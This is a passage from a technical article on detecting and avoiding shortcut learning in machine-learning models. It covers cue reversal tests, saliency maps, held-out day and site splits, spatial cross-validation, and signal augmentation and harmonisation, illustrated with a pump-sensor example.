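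In one of their tests, Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. They had withheld data on education, which differs between the two states. When they decomposed the fall in accuracy, they attributed a substantial part of it to a change in the relation between input and label. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. So the missing variable had caused a fall that an observer could have mistaken for reliance on a shortcut.

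The decomposition identifies the kind of change, but not whether the network learned a shortcut. Suppose the hum marks every worn pump in spring and every intact pump in autumn, and the network uses only the hum. If the engineer applies the method to the hum alone, the same two inputs, hum and no hum, occur in both seasons with opposite labels, so the whole fall in accuracy counts as a changed relation. If she applies it to complete clips with a clearly audible rattle, the inputs seem unfamiliar, because the combination of rattle and hum has disappeared and no autumn clip resembles a spring one.

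Cai and colleagues allow for this by letting the user replace the input with the network's own internal features. A large second term then means that the relationship between those features and the label has changed. A broken shortcut would produce this, but so would a tightened wear limit. The choice of features can also change the diagnosis. When Cai and colleagues compared satellite images from before 2013 with images from 2016 onwards, most of the fall in accuracy came from the first and third terms if they used features from ordinary training, but mainly from the second term if they used features from a network trained to make the two periods indistinguishable.

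The average fall may also hide large differences between groups of samples. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method for finding subgroups with a large fall, after an expert sets the minimum group size and the minimum fall worth investigating. If the pump network failed only on clips where the sensor pairing had changed, the hum would be the most likely cause. An equal fall on all clips would suggest another cause.

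### Removing, restoring and reversing the cue

The engineer can test whether a particular cue caused the fall by changing only that cue. The simplest way is to record from the sensors with the pumps switched off. If the trained network labels these clips "worn" when they come from sensor B and "intact" when they come from sensor A, the background alone is enough to determine its answer. If its answers are random, the test still doesn't rule out the hum. The network may use the hum only when a pump is running, or sensor B may distort the pump's sound in some other way.

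She can also edit the autumn clips so that the hum occurs with the worn pumps again, as it did in spring. Suppose this raises the spring network's accuracy from 70% to 85%. The changed pairing of hum and wear then accounts for 15 of the 20 points lost, and the other five need another explanation. Editing can introduce new artefacts, so she should repeat the test with a hum of a different pitch. If the network relies on the original hum, the new one should not change its accuracy.

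Reversing the cue is more informative than removing it. Noisy recordings or unfamiliar pumps usually lower a network's accuracy towards chance. If accuracy falls far below chance when the cue is reversed, the network must be following the cue to the wrong answer. The photoacoustic study applied this test by reversing the correlation between instrument and disease.

Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, planted cues in speech recordings. The task was to distinguish genuine speech from synthesized or voice-converted speech. They altered all the training recordings of one class, for example by adding white noise, and then altered either the same class or the opposite one in the test data. The table gives the equal error rates of a Gaussian mixture model, a classical statistical classifier. Its rate was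 7.92% without any alteration.

| Alteration | Same class in training and test | Opposite class in test |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.00–0.01% | 99.98–99.99% |
| MP3 compression | 0.00% | 97.85–99.99% |
| Silencing parts without speech | 0.57–2.40% | 81.67–90.53% |
| Coarser encoding of the sound | 0.38–0.41% | 78.79–82.02% |
| Changed loudness | 7.61–7.83% | 8.44–9.00% |

When the white noise was reversed, the classifier went from almost always right to almost always wrong, although the words and voices were the same. Changing the loudness hardly affected this classifier, so a difference between the classes doesn't automatically become a shortcut. Two neural networks were also nearly always wrong when the noise was reversed. The paper prints identical error rates for both, apparently by mistake, so the networks can't be compared.

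Shim and colleagues planted the cues in the training data, so their experiment shows which cues these classifiers readily use, but not which ones the classifiers had learned from the original recordings. Other researchers had already raised concerns that the proportion of silence differs between the genuine and fake speech in this collection. A researcher could test whether a classifier uses this difference by training it on the unaltered recordings and changing the silences only in the test data.

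### What does a highlighted region prove?

Researchers often look for shortcuts with saliency maps, such as the heat maps in the photoacoustic study. If the map highlights a watermark, that does not prove that the network learned to use it.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this inference on three versions of a set of cat and dog photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and the third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first version had learned a shortcut, as their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with the label. Networks trained on the second scored 0.89 on both kinds of test data.

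The maps barely reflected this difference. Five popular methods assigned about twice the average importance to the watermarked area, whether or not the watermark had been informative in training. They even highlighted the area for networks trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method, while whether it had been informative or balanced across the classes in training explained at most 3%.

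Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones had low values. The networks performed just as well. But three of the five methods now assigned less importance to the watermarked area than to the same area without a watermark, even in networks that had learned the shortcut, so the maps depended heavily on the numbers used to store the image.

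The study did not include Grad-CAM, a popular method that uses a network's later layers, and there is some evidence in its favour. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network trained on images in which every car image had a small white square in the top-left corner. On car images without the square, Grad-CAM still highlighted that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a plain saliency map. The corner contained nothing conspicuous, so this result is harder to explain by the image alone. But *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports that Grad-CAM could not reveal a planted patch on a test image that lacked it. The textbook's result may depend on the square always being in the same place.

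Combining saliency maps from many images can help reveal shortcuts. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combined them by the kind of object they highlight and found shortcuts present in only a small fraction of the images. This works best for cues that people can recognise. Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, point out that most such analyses assume a visible cue. An instrument's signature spread across a whole image would be easy to miss.

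A map can therefore help identify what to test, and an intervention can then show whether the network relies on it. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) follows this approach by altering suspected regions inside trained networks and measuring whether performance changes.

### A shortcut that the split leaves intact

A small fall in accuracy does not prove that a network avoided learning a shortcut either. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data. This can happen even when the two sets come from separate recordings.

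Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, analysed 3.6 million network connections, some harmless and some belonging to attacks on household and industrial devices. Apart from a large set of harmless traffic, the connections came from 126 separate captures. The researchers compared a random split with one that kept each capture entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. They also varied the features given to the classifier. One set contained only 55 measurements of a connection's behaviour, such as its duration and packet sizes, and another added six timestamps that gave the absolute date and time. The table shows the macro-F1 of LightGBM, a method based on decision trees.

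| Features | Random split | Captures kept apart | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 88.65% | 92.58% | −3.93 |
| Behaviour and timestamps | 99.57% | 99.28% | 0.29 |

With the timestamps, the score was about 99% under both splits, so the classifier would look sound if judged by its inflation gap alone. The experimenters had recorded the harmless traffic first and then each type of attack in its own period, and Roy and Minu divided the captures within each type. Of the 30 captures of one type, for example, about 24 went into training and six into testing. The test captures of each type therefore came from the same period as the training captures, and a rule that associated the attack periods with attacks still worked.

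In ARP spoofing, an attacker redirects traffic between other devices. LightGBM detected 35.7% of the attack's connections from behaviour alone, and 99.5% when it also had timestamps. About 86% of the connections in the captures of this attack were malicious, so a classifier could do well just by flagging every connection from that period. A linear classifier gained nothing from the timestamps, because it can't easily single out a period in the middle of the timeline.

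The negative gap for behaviour alone is also misleading. The classifier detected more of the attack connections under the random split (94% instead of 89%), as expected if it benefited from training on the same captures. But it also raised more false alarms, which lowered the macro-F1. The score with captures kept apart also varied by about eight points between three random divisions, so a four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

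In use, every new connection would have a later timestamp than any in training, so the learned periods would be useless. As with the EEG blocks, holding out a whole period would leave no training examples of that class. But moving every timestamp in the test set forward by a year would still test whether the classifier relies on the date. The behaviour of each connection would be unchanged, so any loss of accuracy would come from that reliance.

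A small fall can also result from two changes that partly cancel. Suppose the pump network loses ten points in autumn because the hum has changed, but gains eight because a quieter hall makes all the clips easier, so its accuracy falls by only two points. Training a second network on autumn sessions would expose the problem, because that network would benefit from the quieter hall without the loss from the changed hum.

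## How should the held-out days or environments be chosen?

The held-out data should differ from the training data in the same ways as the data the model will meet in use. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026) applies this principle to models that predict the motion of small drones. If such a model is meant for new flights, a researcher should hold out whole flight recordings. A procedure for other data could be:

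1. State where, when and with whose equipment the model will run.
2. List what will be new there, such as the day, device, site or person.
3. Hold out whole units of each kind on the list, and hold them out together if they will be new together.
4. Make every choice about the model without the held-out units.
5. Repeat this with other held-out units and report the score for each.

For the pump engineer, the second and third steps might lead to these tests:

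| Intended use | New in use | Hold out |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling the rest of a partly labelled recording | Only the moment | Random clips |
| Monitoring the same pumps next month | Day | Later days |
| Monitoring pumps bought next year | Day and pump | Later days, with other pumps |
| Selling the system to other factories | Day, pump, sensor and site | Whole factories |

One dataset can support several tests. *Take it Personally* (2026), a study of recognising emotions from a wearable pulse sensor, splits each person's data by full days. In its "cold start" scenario, the training data contain nothing from the test person, as when somebody has just bought the device. In its "personal" scenario, the training data contain only that person's first days.

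A study's main result may not answer a user's question. *Temporal Pseudo-RGB Encoding for Label-Free Detection of VEEV Infection* (2026) tests a method for detecting a virus in human brain cells, using 36 wells on three plates. For the main result, the researchers held out one row of wells across all three plates, so the network had trained on other wells from every test plate. They held out whole plates only in a secondary test, which is more relevant to a laboratory that wants to use the method on new plates.

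### Leaving out a day, or the future

In leave-one-day-out testing, the researcher trains on all days but one, tests on the remaining day, and repeats this until every day has been the test day. Data from Monday to Friday give five scores, and every day is used for both training and testing. But when Wednesday is the test day, the training data include Thursday and Friday. The score therefore measures performance on an unseen day between known ones, which may be easier than a day after all of them.

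To test on future data, she can train on the first two days and test on the third, then train on the first three and test on the fourth, and so on. Pekár, Plný and Hynek (2026), in *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning*, warn that ordinary cross-validation with random groups breaks this order. The rules of *TESSERACT* also require training data to come before test data. This leaves fewer test days and, in the first rounds, less training data.

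Some designs fall between the two. *AESSI* (2026) tests a device worn around the ear that decodes silent speech. For each of six users, the researchers held out the entire final session of 250 trials. The user's own training sessions all came before the test session, but training sessions from other users could come after it, so the paper calls the evaluation retrospective.

The test may also need a gap between the training and test periods. If labelling takes two weeks, the newest training data will be at least two weeks old when the model is used, so the test should include the same delay. A gap also keeps short-lived spurious features in the training data from carrying over into the test data.

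When samples are overlapping windows cut from a signal, the gap between training and test periods needs to be at least one window long, or windows on either side of the split will overlap. If each window contains L measurements and a new window starts every s measurements, neighbouring windows share (L − s)/L of their content. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026), L was 700 and s was 1, so neighbouring windows shared 99.86% of their measurements.

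In that study, among settings that differed only in the step s between windows, raising s from 2 to 100 lowered precision under a random split by a median of 0.256. Less overlap probably explains part of the drop, but the longer step also leaves about a fiftieth as many training windows. The study reports random-split scores only as an upper bound, together with the overlap.

Traces of temperature or wear can last much longer than a window. The researcher can check for them by repeating the test with longer and longer gaps between the training and test data until the score stops falling.

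### The same boundary for every choice

Holding out a day achieves little if researchers have already used it to prepare the data or choose the model. Even scaling each measurement by the minimum and maximum of the whole dataset uses information about the test day. Pekár and colleagues therefore advise splitting the data first and calculating such values from the training set alone.

*Subject-Held-Out Evaluation of Deep Ground Reaction Force Estimators Across Two Laboratories* (2026) follows this rule when it tests networks on data from another laboratory. It standardises the new inputs with statistics from the training laboratory, since a user without data from the new site would have to do the same. If users will collect unlabelled data on site before they start, the test can include that step, as long as it uses no labels from the held-out site.

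Using scores from the test day to choose the best of many models also inflates the chosen model's score. Suppose 20 models are equally good and their scores vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average.

Nested cross-validation avoids this, as *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains. With five days, the engineer first sets Friday aside. She then leaves out Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn to choose the settings, the length of training and the decision threshold. Finally, she retrains on all four of those days and tests once on Friday. Repeating this with each day as the test day takes 20 training runs per setting and five final ones.

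The inner split should keep the days apart too. If she divided the clips from Monday to Thursday at random, she might pick the settings that best memorise days. Friday's score would still accurately measure the chosen network, but that network might be a poor choice. *AESSI* has this weakness in a mild form. It excluded the final session from training, preprocessing and model selection, so its test was clean. But it decided when to stop training by using the last two blocks of each of the user's earlier sessions, and the first eight blocks of those same sessions were in the training set.

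### Three sensors, five days and four classes

Suppose the engineer wants to classify pumps as intact or as having a worn bearing, a leaking seal or a blocked inlet. She has three sensors, A, B and C, and can record on five days. This gives 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 cells, one for each combination of sensor, day and class. If she fills every cell with the same number of clips, the sensor and the day, alone or together, carry no information about the class.

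She can leave some cells empty, but she should do so in groups of four, one from each class. If sensor C is broken on Wednesday, the classes are still balanced on every remaining pair of sensor and day. But if only the leaking pumps are missing on Wednesday, a network that recognises Wednesday can rule out a leak.

If she can make only four recordings a day, she can rotate the sensors:

| Day | Intact | Worn bearing | Leaking seal | Blocked inlet |
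|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A | B | C | A |
| Tuesday | B | C | A | B |
| Wednesday | C | A | B | C |
| Thursday | A | B | C | A |
| Friday | B | C | A | B |

Every class now occurs on every day and every sensor, although balancing the sensors exactly would require a sixth day. A network can still memorise that sensor B on Monday means a worn bearing. This shortcut won't help it on a new day, and the network may learn less about bearings by relying on it.

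In either design, she should record the classes in a new random order each day, or a sensor's gradual warming could reveal the class. She also needs several pumps for each class, because a single pump's own sound would identify its class on every day and every sensor.

The full design lets her measure the effects of a new day and a new sensor separately. She trains on Monday to Thursday with sensors A and B and tests the same network on the other three groups of cells.

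| | Sensors A and B | Sensor C |
|---|---|---|
| Monday to Thursday | Training (32 cells) | New sensor (16 cells) |
| Friday | New day (8 cells) | New day and sensor (4 cells) |

She can use the last group to estimate how well the network will work with a sensor bought later. She has to leave the 24 cells in the other two test groups out of training so that both the day and the sensor are new to the network. She can repeat the test for all 15 pairs of day and sensor.

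Suppose she had recorded each of the four classes on a different day. As with the original two pumps, a rule based on the day would give the same answer for every clip as a rule based on the pump's condition, so no split of these data could distinguish the two. Leaving a gap between training and test clips within each day would remove only the traces that fade within hours.

If Friday is still free, she should record all four classes that day, with each sensor. The rule that relies on the day would do no better than chance on Friday's clips, so she could discover the problem. But to correct it, she would need more mixed days for training.

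### What a later test set can still share

Test data from a later time may be familiar in every other respect. Woo (2026), in *The frame-level leakage trap*, studied networks that separate an image into the colours of its surfaces, called reflectance, and the light falling on them, called shading. The images came from an animated film with 23 scenes. Woo measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

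PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(M²/MSE),

where M is the highest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error. The table gives the reflectance scores of one network, averaged over three training runs, and the corresponding increase in error.

| Test frames | PSNR | Increase in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Random frames | 17.65 dB | – |
| Later frames of the same scenes | 17.28 dB | about 9% |
| New scenes | 16.16 dB | about 41% |

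Testing on later frames from the same scenes produced only a quarter of the fall in decibels. Woo explains that the characters, materials and lighting persist throughout a scene. All the scenes come from one film, so testing on a different film might lower the score further, although the paper claims that holding out whole scenes removes all shared information.

*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) found that grouping the data mattered more than its order in time. The study used the histories of 120 software projects to predict which lines of code developers would soon remove. It measured concordance, the share of pairs of lines that the model ranked in the right order. Random guessing gives a concordance of 0.5.

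| Split | Concordance |
|---|---|
| By file | 0.83 |
| By commit | about 0.75 |
| Training on the past, testing on the future | 0.72 |

A commit is a set of changes that a developer saves together. Lines from one commit have a similar context and often a similar fate, but a split by file can put some in the training set and others in the test set. Keeping each commit's lines in the same set removed about 0.08 of the 0.11 difference, even without separating past from future. Gurov had first attributed the difference to lines that disappear together, but keeping those in the same set lowered the concordance only to 0.77.

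A split by project gave the lowest value. Gurov doesn't recommend it here because it tests how the model would do on a project it has never seen, which is a different question. The result also depended on the test period. Concordance ranged from 0.55 to 0.72 across five future periods, so the value in the table is at the top of the range.

### How many environments are there?

Like the segments of one drone recording, clips from one day tend to be easy or hard together. Suppose accuracy varies from day to day with a standard deviation of τ, and the engineer tests on D days with n clips each. If the average accuracy is p, its standard error is roughly

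√(τ²/D + p(1 − p)/(Dn)).

With τ = 8 points, p = 80%, five days and 1,000 clips per day, the standard error is 3.6 points. The formula for independent clips would give only 0.6. Recording ten times as many clips each day would leave the standard error at 3.6, but recording on ten days instead of five would reduce it to 2.6.

She can calculate an interval by resampling whole days. Suppose leave-one-day-out testing gave 91%, 86%, 84%, 78% and 71%, an average of 82%. She draws five of these scores at random, allowing the same day to come up more than once, and averages them. After several thousand repetitions, she discards the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of the averages. The range of the rest is the 95% interval.

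| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Treating 5,000 clips as independent | 81–83% |
| Resampling the five days | 75–88% |
| t distribution, from the five daily scores | 72–92% |

Resampling so few days usually gives too narrow an interval, so the last row is the safer choice. Even that is approximate, because the five networks share most of their training days. To compare two methods, she should calculate their difference on each day and use those five differences, which removes the variation that affects both methods equally.

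The error can be large. When Gurov allowed for the similarity of lines within a project, the confidence intervals for 15 effects became 2.4 to 19 times as wide. Only six of the effects remained significant, although the analysis included about 350,000 lines.

Testing on more days can't make up for having too few devices. The engineer has only three devices from which to judge how her network will do on sensors in general. *Model validation in machine learning* makes the same point about medical centres, where holding out each of three centres in turn gives three useful experiments but can't describe all possible centres with any precision.

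Repeated training runs don't count as new environments either. Woo found that the random split raised the reflectance scores of three network designs by 1.6 to 2.0 dB, and reports p < 0.01 for each design over three runs. But with three pairs of runs, two of the reported t values, 5.18 and 2.81, correspond to p-values of about 0.04 and 0.11. The evidence is therefore weaker than the paper claims, though the effect had the same direction in all three designs. Shading scores on new scenes had a standard deviation of about 2 dB between runs, which Woo attributes to having only about five test scenes.

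### Can a split be too strict?

A test underestimates how well a model will perform if the test data are farther from the training data than the data the model will be used on. Ecologists have argued about this problem in maps of forest biomass, the mass of living trees per hectare. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) used inventories of 11.8 million trees in central Africa to train a random forest to predict the biomass of squares 1 km wide from satellite images, climate, terrain and soil.

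R² (here the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass) was 0.53 under a random split, but 0.14 when clusters of squares up to 150 km across were held out. In another test, single squares were held out and all training squares within a certain radius were removed, which is the spatial counterpart of leaving a gap between days. R² fell from 0.50 with no gap to about 0.15 at 50 km, and to almost zero beyond 100 km.

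A model given only the coordinates of each square did about as well. A model could also locate a square from the satellite and environmental data, with a typical error of about 25 km. Ploton and colleagues conclude that the forest model had mainly learned to recognise a square's location and predict a biomass similar to that of nearby training squares.

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021), Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues objected that such tests evaluate a map only at places far from any sample. To compare the methods, they treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth, so they could calculate every model's real error. They drew 500 samples of 500 squares for each of three sampling schemes.

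| Sampled squares | Random split | Spatially separated splits |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | Nearly unbiased | Too pessimistic |
| Randomly spread | Nearly unbiased | Too pessimistic |
| Clustered | Too optimistic | Too pessimistic |

Wadoux and colleagues recommend testing on a new random sample of the whole mapped area, in which every location has a known chance of selection. The average over such a sample is an unbiased estimate of the map's accuracy, even if some test squares lie next to training squares. Where this is too expensive, they prefer a random split to a spatial one, although they concede that random splitting fails for clustered data.

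The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The African inventories form dense clusters with large unsampled areas between them, and the Amazon experiment also found the random split too optimistic for this kind of data. The 0.53 was therefore probably too high for the map as a whole. The 0.14 may have been too low for the whole map, because some of it lies close to sampled forest, where predicting from neighbours works, but it was still too high for remote areas.

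Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, repeated the Amazon simulation and added cases with moderately clustered samples and with predictions for a new region. They argue that random splits suit randomly spread samples, that spatial splits suit predictions for new regions, and that most real maps fall between these cases. They recommend a split in which the distances from test points to their nearest training points have a similar distribution to the distances from the map's points to their nearest samples. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes software for making such splits.

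The engineer can match days in the same way. Suppose she records one day a month and wants the network to classify clips from the days in between. Those days are at most about 15 days from a training day, and seven or eight on average. When she leaves out one of the recorded days, the nearest training day is a month away, so the test is probably somewhat too hard. If she plans to use the network next year, the same test is probably too easy. To apply the sampling that Wadoux and colleagues recommend to days, she would pick days at random from the period of use and label some clips from each.

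## Can better data or signal processing remove the shortcut?

Once a test on held-out days has exposed a shortcut, the pump engineer can try to remove it by changing the data and retraining the model the same way. She could filter the hum out of sensor B's clips, add many kinds of hum to all the clips, or record the missing pairs of pump and sensor. *Wireless Fingerprinting via Deep Learning* (Cekic, Gopalakrishnan and Madhow, 2020) compared the first two approaches on radio signals.

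### Undoing a change or adding more of it

Cekic and colleagues used packets from 19 commercial Wi-Fi devices in an indoor setting with hardly any echoes. Their network read only the preamble, the fixed opening of every packet, and identified the sender of 99.6% of the test packets. They describe a received packet as

x = f_θ(x_ideal),

where x_ideal contains the hardware's imperfections and f_θ is the change caused by a nuisance variable θ, such as the carrier frequency offset or the channel. To emulate a day, they gave each device its own value of θ and applied it to all of that device's packets. For another day, they drew new values. Within one emulated day, θ therefore identifies every device.

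Compensation estimates θ and reverses the change. The start of a Wi-Fi preamble repeats every 0.8 microseconds. A 24 kHz offset rotates each repetition by about 7 degrees from the one before, so a program can measure this rotation, calculate the offset and undo it. This method requires a signal with a known structure.

Augmentation adds training packets with further random changes a:

f_a(f_θ(x_ideal)) ≈ f_θ′(x_ideal).

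Each device then appears with many values θ′, which makes θ a less reliable cue. The engineer needs to know how the nuisance variable affects a signal, but not its value in any particular recording. Cekic and colleagues also averaged the network's outputs over up to 100 randomly altered copies of each test packet, which usually raised accuracy further.

### Frequency offsets

In the first experiment, only the frequency offset varied. Guessing would be right about 5% of the time.

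| Method | Accuracy on another emulated day |
|---|---|
| None | 9.7% |
| Augmentation | 91.5% |
| Compensation | 96.4% |

The paper also reports 87.1% for what appears to be the same augmentation, so the advantage of compensation is between five and nine points.

Augmentation worked best when every device received the same set of random offsets. With 20 altered copies of the training data and unaltered test packets, the network scored 82.4% with a shared set and 72.8% when each packet had its own random offset. If the offsets differ between devices, a network can memorise which ones occurred with which device. A shared set prevents this because the added offset alone contains no information about the sender. With only five copies, the shared set did slightly worse than separate offsets for each packet (69.6% against 74.2%).

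Even drawing the added offsets from the same set for every device leaves a trace of the original ones. Suppose device A has an offset of +20 parts per million and device B one of −20, and the added offsets are evenly spread from −40 to +40. The totals then range from −20 to +60 for A and from −60 to +20 for B. Half of A's packets have a total above +20, which never occurs for B, so the network can still recognise them by the offset. Compensation leaves no such trace if the offset is estimated accurately.

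The range of the added changes matters too. In a separate test, Cekic and colleagues trained a network on packets shifted by exactly 20 parts per million in either direction. It correctly classified 99.3% of packets with those shifts but only 3.3% of unshifted ones. When the training shifts were drawn from the whole range, it scored over 90% on both. If the engineer adds artificial hums to her clips, she should vary their pitch and loudness across the full range she expects to meet, including no hum.

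### Channels and their nulls

In their channel experiments, Cekic and colleagues simulated seven paths of random strength between each device and the receiver. A network trained on one emulated day scored 98% on that day and 5.8% on another. They kept the number of training packets the same as they added training days.

| Training days | Accuracy on another day with augmentation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% |
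| 2 | 71.8% |
| 3 | 79.7% |
| 10 | 97.7% |

Augmenting data from a single day fell well short because augmentation can't remove a channel's nulls, the frequencies at which the signal paths cancel one another. At frequency f, the receiver gets H(f)X(f), where X is the transmitted signal and H is the channel. Augmentation with a random channel G turns this into G(f)H(f)X(f), which is still zero wherever H(f) is zero. Every altered copy therefore keeps the original's nulls, and a network can use them to recognise the device's position. Recordings from other days have nulls at other frequencies, which makes this cue less reliable.

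Equalisation compensates for the channel by dividing the signal by a channel estimate made from a known part of the preamble. Even with 20 training days, it scored 26.5 points lower than augmentation. Cekic and colleagues think that the errors left by equalisation mask the hardware's imperfections. For example, a 5% error in the estimate at some frequency is larger than a 2% imbalance between I and Q. Near a null, equalisation also amplifies the noise, because the receiver divides by a number close to zero.

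In the last experiment, both the offset and the channel varied.

| Training days | Augmentation for both | Compensation for the offset, augmentation for the channel |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.9% | 34.0% |
| 5 | 49.4% | 62.6% |
| 10 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| 20 | 90.1% | 91.4% |

Without either remedy, the network scored 5% even after training on 20 days, which is about chance for 19 devices. The extra days alone didn't help, probably because the network could memorise all 380 combinations of offset and channel (20 days times 19 devices), each of which belonged to one device. With equalisation added to either remedy for the offset, the network scored about 10%.

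### Emulated days and real ones

Cekic and colleagues emulated all these days by altering one collection of clean packets, so the test days differed from the training days only in the variables that the augmentation also varied. On a real day, the oscillator can be warmer, the radio can have been restarted, or the receiver can be different. The 90% result therefore measures how well augmentation works when the engineer has listed the right nuisance variables and modelled them correctly.

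A second difficulty is that each device's clean packets may have come from a single session. Other traces of that session would then be in both the training and test data, and the network could have used them. Cekic and colleagues also simulated 19 transmitters that differed only in I/Q imbalance and amplifier distortion, which excludes such traces. With 20 days of training data, augmentation raised accuracy on a new day from about 8% to 86%, and compensating for the offset while augmenting for the channel raised it to 92%. A network can evidently learn hardware imperfections this way. But the simulated imperfections covered the full range the Wi-Fi standard allows, and radios of one model may be much more alike.

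Results on real recordings are less encouraging. In the DARPA collection, accuracy on another day was still only 17% after equalisation. Elmaghbub and Hamdaoui (2023), in *EPS*, describe as marginal the gains of earlier studies that augmented recordings with standard channel models. They also warn that equalisation can remove features of the device. The preamble passes through the transmitter's hardware before it reaches the channel, so an estimate of the channel includes part of the hardware's distortion. Dividing the signal by that estimate removes that part of the distortion.

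### A representation that keeps the oscillator

Elmaghbub and Hamdaoui instead changed what the network receives, as AlHazbi and colleagues did with their pictures of the I/Q clouds. Their representation, the envelope power spectrum, is meant to preserve the effect of the transmitter's oscillator and suppress most of the rest. If the transmitter's carrier differs from the receiver's by Δf, the I component of the received signal is proportional to

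a(t) · cos(2πΔf·t + φ(t)),

where a and φ are the amplitude and phase of the message. The cosine makes the signal swell and fade, which produces the humps described in their warm-up study. They trace the outline of these humps, the envelope, subtract its average and calculate how strong each frequency in it is. The position of the resulting peaks depends on Δf. Echoes change the strength of a wave and delay it, but a stationary echo doesn't change its frequency, so the peaks should stay in place when a device moves to another spot.

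The test used 15 Wi-Fi devices that had warmed up for 12 minutes, and the same type of network for both inputs. The ranges cover the different choices of training and test data.

| New in the test | Raw I/Q samples | Envelope power spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 87.5–89.8% | 89.7–98.4% |
| Distance from the receiver (1, 2 or 3 m) | 24.7–61.4% | 91.3–99.7% |
| Random positions within 3 m | 40.2% and 58.2% | 93.1% and 98.1% |

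In tests on real held-out environments, the average gain was about 50 points for a new distance but only about 4.5 points for a new day. The gain for a new day was small because the network with raw samples lost little accuracy when the room had hardly changed from day to day and the devices stayed one metre from the receiver.

The envelope spectrum also discarded useful information. When Elmaghbub and Hamdaoui trained on the second day and tested on the first, the network that used the envelope spectrum classified every packet from device 10 as coming from device 14. With raw samples from the same two days, the network distinguished these devices almost perfectly. The two devices probably had nearly the same frequency offset and differed in some other imperfection that the envelope spectrum suppresses. With hundreds of devices, many more would have similar offsets.

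The two studies differ on whether the offset is a core feature. Cekic and colleagues remove it because an oscillator's frequency shifts by a few parts per million per degree and changes with age, and because an attacker can imitate the offset. Elmaghbub and Hamdaoui rely on it, but their devices had warmed up and their receiver used a very stable external clock. The offset may be a good feature for recognising honest devices with one stable receiver, but it is risky for detecting attackers or for use with many receivers.

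*Towards Robust RF Fingerprint Identification Using Spectral Regrowth and Carrier Frequency Offset* (2024) identifies transmitters by the distortion their amplifiers add at frequencies the message doesn't use, then corrects the network's predictions with the estimated carrier frequency offset. Identification therefore doesn't rely on the oscillator alone.

### Harmonising scanners

In brain imaging, researchers often correct measurements such as the thickness of the cortex for differences between scanners. They call this harmonisation, and *Spatially-informed Image Harmonization Results in Improved Scanner Effect Removal and Prediction* (2026) still describes the ComBat method as the state of the art. ComBat assumes that a measurement y from scanner s is

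y = α + xβ + γₛ + δₛε,

where α is the overall average, xβ the effect of known traits x such as age, γₛ a shift and δₛ a change of scale due to the scanner, and ε the remaining variation. It estimates these quantities and calculates the corrected value

α + xβ + (y − α − xβ − γₛ)/δₛ.

Whether subtracting each sensor's average works depends on which pumps each sensor recorded. Suppose the energy at the rattle's pitch is 2 for an intact pump and 6 for a worn one, and sensor B differs from sensor A only by adding 1 to every reading. If the engineer has recorded both pumps with both sensors, the average is 4 for sensor A and 5 for sensor B. After she subtracts these averages, the intact pump has a value of −2 and the worn pump +2 on either sensor. But if A recorded only the intact pump and B only the worn one, the averages are 2 and 7, and every corrected value is 0, so the correction has removed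 the rattle along with the hum.

In *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) measured this loss on brain scans and intensive-care records. They chose some patients so that each site had mostly one class or a narrow age range, and others so that the sites were balanced. They fitted a version of ComBat on the training data.

| Task | Sites | No correction | ComBat | ComBat with the test labels |
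|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (average error in years) | Different ages | 6.2 | 15.9 | 4.3 |
| Age (average error in years) | Same ages | 6.3 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Dementia or mild impairment (AUROC) | Mostly one class each | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Dementia or mild impairment (AUROC) | Balanced | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Death from sepsis (AUROC) | Almost only one class each | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Death from sepsis (AUROC) | Balanced | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

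When the sites differed in age, ComBat removed nearly all the information about age, and the model predicted the average age for everybody. Researchers can prevent this by including the label, here age, among the traits x that ComBat preserves. But correcting the test data then requires its labels, which is leakage. When the sites were balanced, harmonisation neither hurt nor clearly helped.

The good scores in the last column are less impressive than they seem. Ages within each of the four sites had a standard deviation of 4.2 years on average, so a program that predicted the average age at each person's site, without using any brain data, would have an error of at most 4.2 years. That is slightly less than the 4.3 in the table.

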